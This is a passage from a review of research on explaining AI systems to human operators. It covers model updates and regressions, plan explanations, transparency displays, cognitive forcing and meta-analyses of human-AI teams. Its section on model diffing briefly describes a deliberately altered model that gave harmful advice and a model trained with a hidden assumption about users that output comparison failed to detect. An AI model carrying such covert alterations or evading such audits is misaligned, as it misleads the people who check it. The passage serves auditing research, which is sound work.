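L is the ordinary measure of error on a case. D equals L if the old version got the case right and zero if it didn't. With λ = 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts double. Developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but further gains made the classifiers noticeably less accurate. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well, since the old one was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

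An operator is affected only by changes in how the machine handles the kinds of cases they meet. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, therefore adapted the training penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. Personalization could also give each operator a slightly different machine, which would make it harder for colleagues to share what they have learned.

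Even a perfectly compatible update needs explaining. If the new version kept all 80 successes and added ten more, the operator would be safe, but would keep redoing those ten cases by hand until someone told them about the improvement.

### The smallest correction that makes a plan look sensible

Model reconciliation is a method for working out what to tell someone whose understanding of a task differs from the machine's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, developed it for planning software. Such software has an explicit model of the task, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. The person has a model too, and may think the machine's plan is foolish because the two models differ. The method looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that

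cost of the machine's plan = cost of the best plan,

with both costs worked out in the person's model after adding E.

Their example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block across a room. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. To someone who doesn't know the robot, tucking in the arm looks like a waste of time. This person's model lacks three facts:

- The robot can't move safely unless its arm is tucked in.
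- It can't move safely unless its torso is lowered.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The software starts from the person's model, tries corrections, and checks after each one whether the plan has become the best. Here it needs only one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm.

The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later learn that the torso must be lowered, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. Including the third fact prevents this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to the person's model can undo it. Several explanations may also tie for shortest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

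All this assumes that the software already has the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a real robot would have to learn it. They also assumed that the person can find the best plan as well as the software can.

Later researchers have tried to relax the first assumption. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for several possible user models at once. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, how the user's understanding differs from the robot's. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), the person and the robot can correct each other in conversation. But if the software is wrong about what someone believes, it may correct a mistake the person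 never made and leave the real one uncorrected.

After a retraining, developers could use the old version as a stand-in for the operator's mental model of the machine, because the operator's beliefs came largely from working with that version. Suppose the vehicle used to cross fords up to 50 centimetres deep and now stops at 30. The operator would need to hear only about this change. However, model reconciliation needs an explicit list of such limits, which a neural network doesn't provide, so someone would first have to discover the new limit by testing the vehicle.

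### What the National Academies asked for

In its Research Objective 5-7, on explaining learned information and change, the National Academies committee called for quick ways to tell operators about such changes. It wanted these methods to cover a machine's underlying reasoning as well as its behaviour, and suggested using the operator's prior understanding as a benchmark. It linked this to psychological research on change awareness, or whether people notice that something is different. The committee also doubted that anyone could fully explain what causes a deep-learning system's behaviour. If the committee is right, an operator might learn what had changed but not why.

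Telling operators when a planned update happened is easy. Hatherley discusses update cards, short notes that list a new version's accuracy, the changes in its training data and its known weaknesses. They would be impractical for a system that changes every other day, and too general to help a doctor with a particular patient. He also considers bi-factual explanations, which would explain why a patient got one diagnosis today when a similar patient got a different one last month. Researchers have done little work on these explanations, and he expects them to be approximations that could make users overconfident.

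Much research on human-machine teams still leaves out change. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that neither the person nor the machine adapted to the other in 23 of them, while both adapted in only seven.

### Language models that change under the same prompt

Suppliers of language models often release new versions, and a user can switch to one by changing a single name in a program. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested how switching versions affects a task much like an analyst's. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the models' grades with those given by people.

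When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on another. Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong. They describe this as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but it fits their accuracy figures only as a share of all judgements. On that reading, the compatibility score was about 0.5. In the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong, which implies a score of about 0.95.

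The prompt mattered as much as the model. With a second prompt, which split each judgement into a series of questions, the same GPT update slightly improved agreement with the human grades. An analyst therefore can't use a supplier's benchmark results, or a colleague's experience with another prompt, to predict how an update will affect their own work.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the causes by having Gemini 3.8 Flash classify what had gone wrong in the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini versions. With the simpler prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage (31.3%). With the series of questions, the newer version reasoned soundly in 18.3% of the failures but gave a final grade that contradicted its reasoning. An analyst who read only the reasoning would have missed those errors. The study comes closer than most work to explaining a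 change in reasoning, as the committee wanted. However, written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its grade, and the researchers checked only 50 of the classifications by hand.

Operators would benefit from knowing which cases an update is likely to have broken. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict these cases for small open models. They call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, so the negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score. In one example, the older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one chose the howler monkey.

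The new model's confidence was the best predictor of flips on multiple-choice questions. For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text more often helped. No signal worked best everywhere, and the results depended on knowing which answers the old model had got right. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time with that knowledge but 59% to 63% without it, not far above the 50% expected from chance.

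Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This repaired some flips but lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three updates they discuss in detail gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Someone who checked the flagged cases by hand could keep the improvements but would miss many of the flips.

Developers can also look for such problems before a release. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that alters inputs in ways that shouldn't affect a text classifier's decision, then compares how often each version of the classifier changes its answer. Across three updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Operators could use a list of the regressions that developers decide to accept.

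### Describing the difference between two versions

A test for known faults can miss a change that nobody expected. Model diffing is meant to find such changes by comparing two models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a version that needs no access to the models' workings:

1. Both models respond to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
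2. Another language model lists the differences between each pair of responses.
3. Software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A language model checks each sentence against 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appears and whether the sentence names the right model.

Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method based on sparse features, the learned patterns that researchers use to read a network's activity. The two were about equally accurate, but the feature method tended to describe details. For example, it reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up tables, when the other method simply reported more tables. An operator would find the description in terms of tables easier to use.

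Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The preview version used tables in 13.9% of its responses, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, and equations in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. Both methods also detected that a deliberately altered model gave harmful advice, though it did so in only 3.4% of cases.

Neither method detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its responses to these prompts. Prompts from an operator's own work would reveal more of the changes that matter there, but comparing outputs can't reveal a change that doesn't appear in them. Kempf and colleagues think the methods haven't been tested enough to serve as safety audits on their own.

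### Watching the old and new agents side by side

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested with 280 participants whether people can use a description of a change. An agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its moves, and the software then proposed the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

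One group learned only that the agent had been updated and could not refuse the update. The others watched the old and new agents side by side before choosing between them, either on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

The choice of board mattered most when the update was harmful. People who saw the board with the greatest contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time, as judged by average performance on 18 boards. Those who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. This was probably because the new agent often did better on the corrected board, which hid the damage elsewhere. Yet both groups found the demonstrations about equally satisfying, and people who saw the corrected board felt better able to see what their feedback had done.

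This meets part of the committee's request. A short demonstration conveyed a change in behaviour by comparing it with what people already knew, but it didn't explain the change in reasoning. The method also has a weakness outside the laboratory, because the software needed a reliable score for both agents to find the board with the greatest contrast. A developer who had such scores could tell the operator which version was better on average. The demonstration would still show where the versions differ, but a single extreme case can mislead. A vehicle that is safer on almost every road might look worse if the operator saw only the one river crossing where it now gets stuck.

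## When, how much and in what form to explain during a task

Someone comparing two versions of a vehicle before a mission can give the comparison their full attention. Once the vehicle is moving, reading an explanation takes time away from watching the road or the map. Suppose the vehicle sends 40 words about why it is leaving the road. At four words a second, the operator needs ten seconds to read them. At 30 km/h, the vehicle covers 83 metres in that time, which may take it past a junction.

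The earlier formula for team accuracy gives a rough limit on an explanation's length. In that example, the explanation that exposed errors raised the team's accuracy from 0.816 to 0.852, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. If a wrong decision scores 100 points less than a right one, the explanation adds 3.6 points on average. If each second away from the rest of the task loses half a point, reading for more than about seven seconds, or 28 words, loses more points than the explanation adds. The limit would be higher if the penalty for a mistake were larger, or lower if the task were busier.

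People can also read an explanation without making better decisions. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, asked 87 optometrists whether to refer patients to a glaucoma specialist. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with an AI's help, but explanations did not improve their performance. Post-hoc explanations, which software produces after a model has reached its answer, also made them more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

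### Before, during or after the mission

Explaining the machine beforehand can reduce the need for explanations during the task. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compares ways of preparing people to direct an agent that searches for targets in a surveillance game. Its quiz covers what a briefing might teach, such as whether the agent will go for a distant cluster of targets or a single one nearby, and whether it will make a detour to identify targets on the way to its assigned area. An operator who knows the answers doesn't need a message every time the agent flies past a target. But a briefing covers only the situations its writers thought of, and an update to the agent can make it wrong.

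Explaining after a mission takes no time or attention away from it, and the after-action review that Dodge and colleagues tested helped people find more of an agent's faults. But explanations given afterwards come too late to help with that mission.

The dispute over live displays that the National Academies committee reported is about what to explain in between. Mica Endsley is among those who think such displays are more necessary when machines keep learning. If last week's retraining lowered the maximum depth of water the vehicle will cross, the display may be the only way to find out before the vehicle stops at a ford.

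By contrast, Miller (2021) would leave such information to briefings and debriefings because people in a demanding military operation are too busy to review it.

The experiments so far favour Endsley's view, though not decisively. The committee cites a review by Wickens and colleagues (2022) of 15 studies, which found significant support for using live transparency to remedy "out-of-the-loop" performance, the poor performance of people who have been monitoring a machine and suddenly have to step in. In most of the workload studies the committee cites, people did not feel busier with more transparent displays, although in one on uncertainty information they did. But feeling busy is a poor measure of the burden Miller has in mind. The expert Minecraft builders worked more slowly with explanations but did not report significantly more workload.

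The two positions are easier to reconcile if each piece of information is considered separately. The vehicle's general rule for fords belongs in the briefing because it applies on every mission. The operator needs to learn of any departure from the rule as it happens, but a few words are enough. The full reasons can wait for the debriefing unless the operator has to approve the departure.

A robot can also explain only its larger steps. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes TEAMS, a firefighting robot that proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself without explaining individual turns. Firefighters normally steer such robots through a camera, which is difficult in poor visibility. Verhagen also found in simulations that the effects of transparency and explanations depend on how much the partners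 need each other to finish the task, so a display that suits one division of work may not suit another.

### Three levels of live information

The situation-awareness-based transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a scheme for deciding what a live display should contain. It adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to what an operator needs to know about an agent:

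- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing now, including its goals, plans and progress. The vehicle might display "Leaving the road for the farm track."
- Level 2 adds its reasoning: "Bridge appears blocked."
- Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is: "Rejoining the road in ten minutes, 70% confident."

Level 2 gives a reason, so it is an explanation in the sense used so far, while levels 1 and 3 are display transparency. The model therefore includes a short explanation in the live display instead of leaving all reasons for the debriefing.

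Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the levels with people who managed several unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent. One display gave level 1 alone, another gave levels 1 and 2, and a third gave all three. The National Academies committee quotes results in which adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding uncertainty increased correct use by a further 2% and correct rejection by a further 14%. Mercado and colleagues concluded that correct use improved only with the first addition, so the 2% rise is weak evidence that adding uncertainty improves correct use.

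The reasoning raised both correct use and correct rejection, as a designer would hope. A message that merely persuaded people would have raised correct use but lowered correct rejection. The uncertainty information helped almost entirely by making people reject bad advice.

The benefit of showing the machine's reasoning and uncertainty depends on how often the machine is wrong. We can estimate it with the formula by treating the reported changes as percentage points and assuming that the operator is right 60% of the time after rejecting advice. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the reasoning adds about 5.0 points to the team's accuracy and the uncertainty information adds another 2.3. If the machine is right only half the time, the gains are 5.8 and 4.6 points. A display designer with little space therefore has more reason to include uncertainty when the machine is unreliable.

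Because each display contained everything in the one before, the experiment can't show whether uncertainty would have helped without the reasoning. The uncertainty figure also has to reflect how likely the system is to be wrong. A vehicle may report 95% confidence when it has mistaken a shadow for a hole in the bridge, just as the trivia agents were sometimes very confident of wrong answers.

A single percentage can also obscure the source of the uncertainty. The committee describes a model by Endsley and Jones that separates four kinds of uncertainty. For the vehicle, there might be mud on the camera (uncertain data), software that tends to confuse shadows with gaps (uncertain comprehension), a farm track that rain could soften within the hour (uncertain projection) and a detour that might not reach the destination in time (uncertain decision). An operator who knows only that confidence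 is 70% can't tell what to check, whereas one who knows that the camera is muddy can ask for a picture from another angle.

Even a simple confidence display can slow people down. Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that the way a system displayed its confidence significantly affected how long people took to decide. Other experiments the committee cites found that uncertainty information improved performance without raising trust. This is reasonable if the information helps by making people doubt the machine when they should.

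### When more detail helps

The committee uses Chakraborti's word "soliloquies" for explanations that go through all of the machine's reasoning. They contain more than the person wants to know, and in the worst case the person can't follow them.

More detail can also make a system seem worse. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested a breast cancer diagnosis AI with four levels of explanation. Clinicians rated the fourth and most detailed version as significantly harder to understand than the first, by 0.46 of a point against the first version's average of about 3.2. They also thought it less accurate. The paper attributes this to too much information, but the ratings don't fall steadily as detail increases. The second version also seemed less accurate than the first, while the third did not. Something about the content of the second and fourth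 versions may have put clinicians off. None of the versions significantly changed clinicians' trust.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* describes an experiment on diagnosing spacecraft faults, in which sessions mixed faults with high and low diagnostic uncertainty. People did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the more advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. This suggests that a display should be brief for routine faults and give more detail when several diagnoses remain possible. However, the machine would have to detect when its diagnosis was uncertain, and it would still give only a brief explanation when it was confident but wrong.

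*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator where the situation keeps changing. It assesses performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference together. Designers need all five because a display can do well on one and badly on another.

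The form of a message matters as well as its length. A spoken message leaves the operator's eyes free for the map, but in the Overcooked experiment with spoken messages, speech had a drawback that a designer might not expect.

### A cook that announces its next job

Fernandes and Sardinha used an agent whose upper level, called the manager, chose one of twelve subtasks at every step of a game that ran at ten frames a second. A lower-level worker carried out each choice. The manager had learned by playing with a copy of itself.

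The researchers first tried displaying every choice to eight graduate students, who found the stream overwhelming. Many of the changes were brief fluctuations that didn't affect the teamwork. The researchers therefore wrote four triggers, in order of priority, for when the agent should speak:

1. The person is standing in the agent's way, or close to its path ("Excuse me, I want to…").
2. The agent has chosen a subtask that the soup can't progress without, such as adding the last onion.
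3. The agent has walked a set distance since its last message.
4. The manager has switched to a new subtask.

After each message, the agent had to stay silent for at least six seconds. It could therefore send at most about 14 messages in an 80-second game, while the manager made about 800 choices. One group saw each message at the bottom of the screen for four seconds, and the other heard the same words in a synthetic voice.

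Thirty-eight people each played four games. Fourteen had no messages, 14 read them and ten heard them. Those with messages averaged 11 points fewer than those without, but the difference was not significant in so small a sample. Detecting an effect that size with the usual 80% probability would have required about 60 people in each of two groups. Still, the published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of messages that runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely for players like these.

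Fernandes and Sardinha find some hope in the rate of improvement. Scores rose by 11.2 points per game for people who heard messages, 8.0 for those who read them and 4.6 for those who had none. These differences weren't significant either, and much of the gap arises because people with messages started worse. Straight lines fitted to the scores rise from about 118 in the first game to 132 in the last for people without messages, and from about 100 to 128 for people with them. The messages may have distracted people at first and become easier to use or ignore with practice, but there is little sign that people with messages ended up better.

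The clearest result was that people rated their partnership with the agent lower when its messages were spoken. On a seven-point scale, they rated their bond with it at 4.65 without messages, 4.26 with written ones and 3.23 with spoken ones. The spoken group differed significantly from each of the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The overall result narrowly survived a correction for testing 13 rating scales (p = 0.003 against a threshold of 0.0038).

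The researchers think speech made people expect the agent to keep its word. But several people in the written group said they hadn't noticed the messages until late in the experiment. One had been watching the middle of the screen and missed the text below it. The written messages may have done no harm to the bond simply because people didn't read them. The quality of the voice, which depended on each person's browser and operating system, may also have contributed to the harm in the spoken group.

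The spoken group had only ten people, so the finding needs repeating. The participants were also mostly young and experienced with video games, so they may have worked out the agent's habits without help. Ratings of mental workload hardly differed between speech and text, so the experiment gives no evidence that listening was easier than reading.

Fernandes and Sardinha recommend changing the agent before abandoning spoken announcements. If the manager had to keep to a subtask for several seconds, its announcements would describe a plan. But the agent might then be slower to adapt, for example when the person picks up the onion it had said it would fetch. One participant wanted the agent to notice a player's mistakes and either wait or suggest a correction, such as "Get out the way", instead of announcing that it was trying to serve a plate. This would require a model of what the person is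 trying to do, which the agent lacked.

### Savings that come later

In medicine, explanations that slow doctors down can reduce the number of patients they see. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy, opinions of the AI and workflow.

*Co-Annotator* (2026) reports on trainee eye doctors who looked for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They worked first without help, then with an overlay that marked where to look, then without help again. The overlay didn't make them faster while they had it. Most formed their own view of the image before switching the overlay on, which added a step. In the final stage, they spent 28% less time on each eye than in the first, and their accuracy was about the same across all three stages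 (0.93, 0.89 and 0.90).

The researchers think the trainees had learned where to look. If so, the overlay worked as training, and a hospital that measured only the guided session would have thought it useless. But people also get faster with practice, and comparing the same doctors before and after can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the overlay. Correct diagnoses per minute rose from 2.9 to 4.4, but the increase was not significant.

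### Making the person answer first

Some trainees chose to read the image before turning on the overlay, and some designers require that order because people seldom study each explanation individually. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that most people form a general view of how good the AI is and then follow it or not by habit. The mere presence of an explanation can strengthen that habit.

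Their remedy is cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 199 people online and asked them to improve meals shown in photographs. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and similarity of flavour for each. Three designs delayed this help:

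- People saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- People made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds, behind a message that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion appeared.

Other groups either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a warning when the AI's confidence was low. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

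People gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. Those with a high "need for cognition", a psychologist's term for enjoying mental effort, benefited most from the designs. A hospital that introduced such a design might therefore help the doctors who most enjoy mental effort and mainly annoy the rest.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed particularly with people low in need for cognition. This may be because forcing people to think helps only if thinking can reveal the AI's error. A person who stops to think about a meal can compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, but nobody can look up whether a patient will be violent next year.

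*AI Watchdog* also cites a test of partial solutions, where the AI leaves some of the work to the person. People relied less on wrong answers with partial solutions than with no explanation, but complete solutions worked even better. This agrees with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a full path was easy to check. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea to plans that an AI makes for a writing task. It also warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

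Professionals worry about the time. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists discussed designs such as looking at the image of the eye before the AI's findings appear on it. Three firmly believed that such designs would improve accuracy but reduce efficiency, and three others doubted that their diagnoses could get more accurate. One said "no thanks" to justifying every abnormality he found. All thought the designs could help train inexperienced staff. Yet the problem these designs address deserves to be taken seriously, since Gomez and colleagues found in the glaucoma study that explanations drew optometrists' decisions closer to the AI's recommendations.

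A vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels another 250 metres of farm track during a 30-second delay, so a forcing design is practical only if the vehicle can safely stop while the operator decides. The operator would also need something to base a first answer on, so the display would have to show the picture of the bridge before the vehicle's conclusion.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller (not the Miller who doubts live explanation) goes further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), where he argues for what he calls evaluative AI. The person decides which possibilities to consider, and the machine supplies the evidence for and against each. The machine makes no recommendation, so the person can't accept one out of habit.

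Statistics offers one way to produce such evidence. The weight of evidence that an observation e gives to a hypothesis h is

log₂ [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing e if h is true, and P(e | not h) is the probability of seeing it if h is false. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the bridge is blocked. The camera shows a dark band across it, which happens with 80% of blocked bridges and 40% of open ones, so the weight is log₂ 2, or +1. Two lorries have apparently crossed in the past ten minutes, which happens with 5% of blocked bridges and 40% of open ones. That gives a weight of log₂ ⅛, or −3.

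If the two observations are independent under either hypothesis, their weights add up to −2. If the bridge was also equally likely to be blocked or open beforehand, the odds of a blockage are one to four, a probability of 20%. A display that showed this total would in effect be making a recommendation. An evaluative display would list the two observations with their weights and leave the judgement to the operator, who might know that the report about the lorries came from a different bridge.

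Two experiments described earlier come close to this design, though both kept the AI's answer on the screen. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the case for a second answer followed doubtful advice less often, but their final decisions were not significantly better. Evidence on both sides may therefore keep people from accepting some wrong answers without helping them find the right ones.

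The wording of the evidence can also affect whom people hold responsible. Verhagen found that people took on more moral responsibility for a decision when an agent explained its possible consequences. In Matschak and colleagues' car-valuation experiment, people who found the AI more transparent tended to hold it more responsible. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but explaining consequences may remind people that the choice is theirs, while a list of input scores may not.

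Evaluative AI requires more of the operator's attention than any other design here, because the operator has to weigh every item for every possibility. An analyst with an hour to decide about a cargo ship could work this way, but the operator of the vehicle would first have to order it to stop.

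## What experiments with people show overall

Experiments on explanations often produce conflicting results. Many are small, their tasks differ, and researchers don't always compare explanations with the same thing. A meta-analysis partly makes up for the small size of individual experiments by pooling the results of many, but readers can easily misread its result if they don't know what was compared.

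### Compared with what?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 102 people judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a given level. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answer, and some saw its answer with an explanation. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people who saw its explanations were right 74% of the time. How good that score looks depends on whether it is compared with the scores of people who worked alone or with the AI's own.

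| Explained advice (74%) compared with | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 46% | +28 points |
| People who saw the AI's answer without an explanation | 68% | +6 points |
| The better of person and AI, here the AI | 75% | −1 point |

Someone deciding whether to introduce a machine at all may want the comparison with people working alone, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. A designer deciding whether to add explanations to an existing display needs the comparison with unexplained advice. When either the person or the machine could do the job alone, the comparison with the better of the two matters.

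Experiments also score performance on different scales, so researchers convert the results into a standardised effect size. The usual one here is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the first and second groups, and s is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person's score lies from their group's average. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of g to come out too large in small experiments. If the first group averages 74%, the second averages 68%, and s is 12 points, g is about 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group outscores about 69% of the second. A g of zero means the averages are the same, and a negative g means the first group did worse.

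### The small gain from the explanation itself

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks with right and wrong answers, such as deciding whether a borrower would repay a loan or whether a mushroom was edible. He left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because practice with one could affect how they did with the next.

Compared with working alone, explained advice improved people's performance by g = 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), based on about 4,589 participants. Compared with unexplained advice, it improved performance by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants. If s were 12 points, as in the example above, a gain of 0.09 would be about one extra right answer in every hundred. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

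The estimate of 0.09 has been stable. Leaving out any one study gives a figure between 0.08 and 0.10. A smaller analysis of 14 papers, Haag (2024), *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also found 0.09, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.18. The larger analysis, with nearly twice as many papers, has a narrower interval.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its methods could have distorted the result, for example through unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants. Explanations added 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were in the high-risk group, so the last figure is uncertain. Without them, the overall gain falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is no longer distinguishable from zero. In the comparison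 with people working alone, however, the effect was larger in the low-risk studies.

People may have used the explanations even though the average is this small. Explanations may help when the AI is right and mislead when it is wrong, as in two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. These gains and losses can nearly cancel within a single study, and a meta-analysis of overall accuracy can't separate them.

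Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49). Compared with unexplained advice, feature attributions raised performance by 0.11 and explanations by example raised it by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02. This ranking is not a good reason to choose feature attributions, because they came last in the 2024 analysis, at 0.06, behind examples at 0.18 and counterfactuals at 0.17.

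These categories may be too broad. Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well its form suits the task, and the same form can suit one task but not another. Fok and Weld similarly point out that highlighted text makes some answers easy to check but not others. Nobody has yet pooled the experiments by how easily people could check the answer, which would be a more interesting comparison than one between formats.

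### Teams that do worse than their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI system gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

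The figure of 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which the AI helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks.

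| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If they are right, an operator's skill may improve the team's performance more than any explanation on the display. Better models would also make the operator's job harder, because the AI would outperform the operator on more tasks and overruling it would more often be a mistake.

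An operator who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping, because that average counts every error equally and the operator may catch the rare one that would sink the vehicle in a river. The law may also require a person to decide. In such cases, comparing the pair with people working alone is more relevant than comparing it with the better partner alone.

The division of work may also have hurt the teams' performance. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a substantial loss. The average was also positive (0.19) for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, but it was not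 significantly different from zero.

### Finding out the right answer afterwards

Participants may have done poorly because they had no way to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' figures. Only ten papers included a condition with outcome feedback, where experimenters told people the right answer after each case. In a typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session without practice or feedback.

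In experiments with explanations, teams that got feedback outperformed their better partner working alone by g = 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48), while teams that got none did worse by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). The loss without feedback is thus fairly well established, but the effect with feedback could be zero or negative. The estimate with feedback also rests on only 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 without it. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

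Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, after forty detours, an operator might notice that the vehicle's reports of blocked bridges tend to be false when they are based on a dark band on the road and the sun is low. To notice this, the operator needs explanations of what each report was based on and feedback on which reports were false.

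However, Berger and colleagues stress that the evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies experimentally varied whether people got feedback. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn, or their studies may differ in other ways that affect the result. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes some alternative explanations less likely but doesn't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

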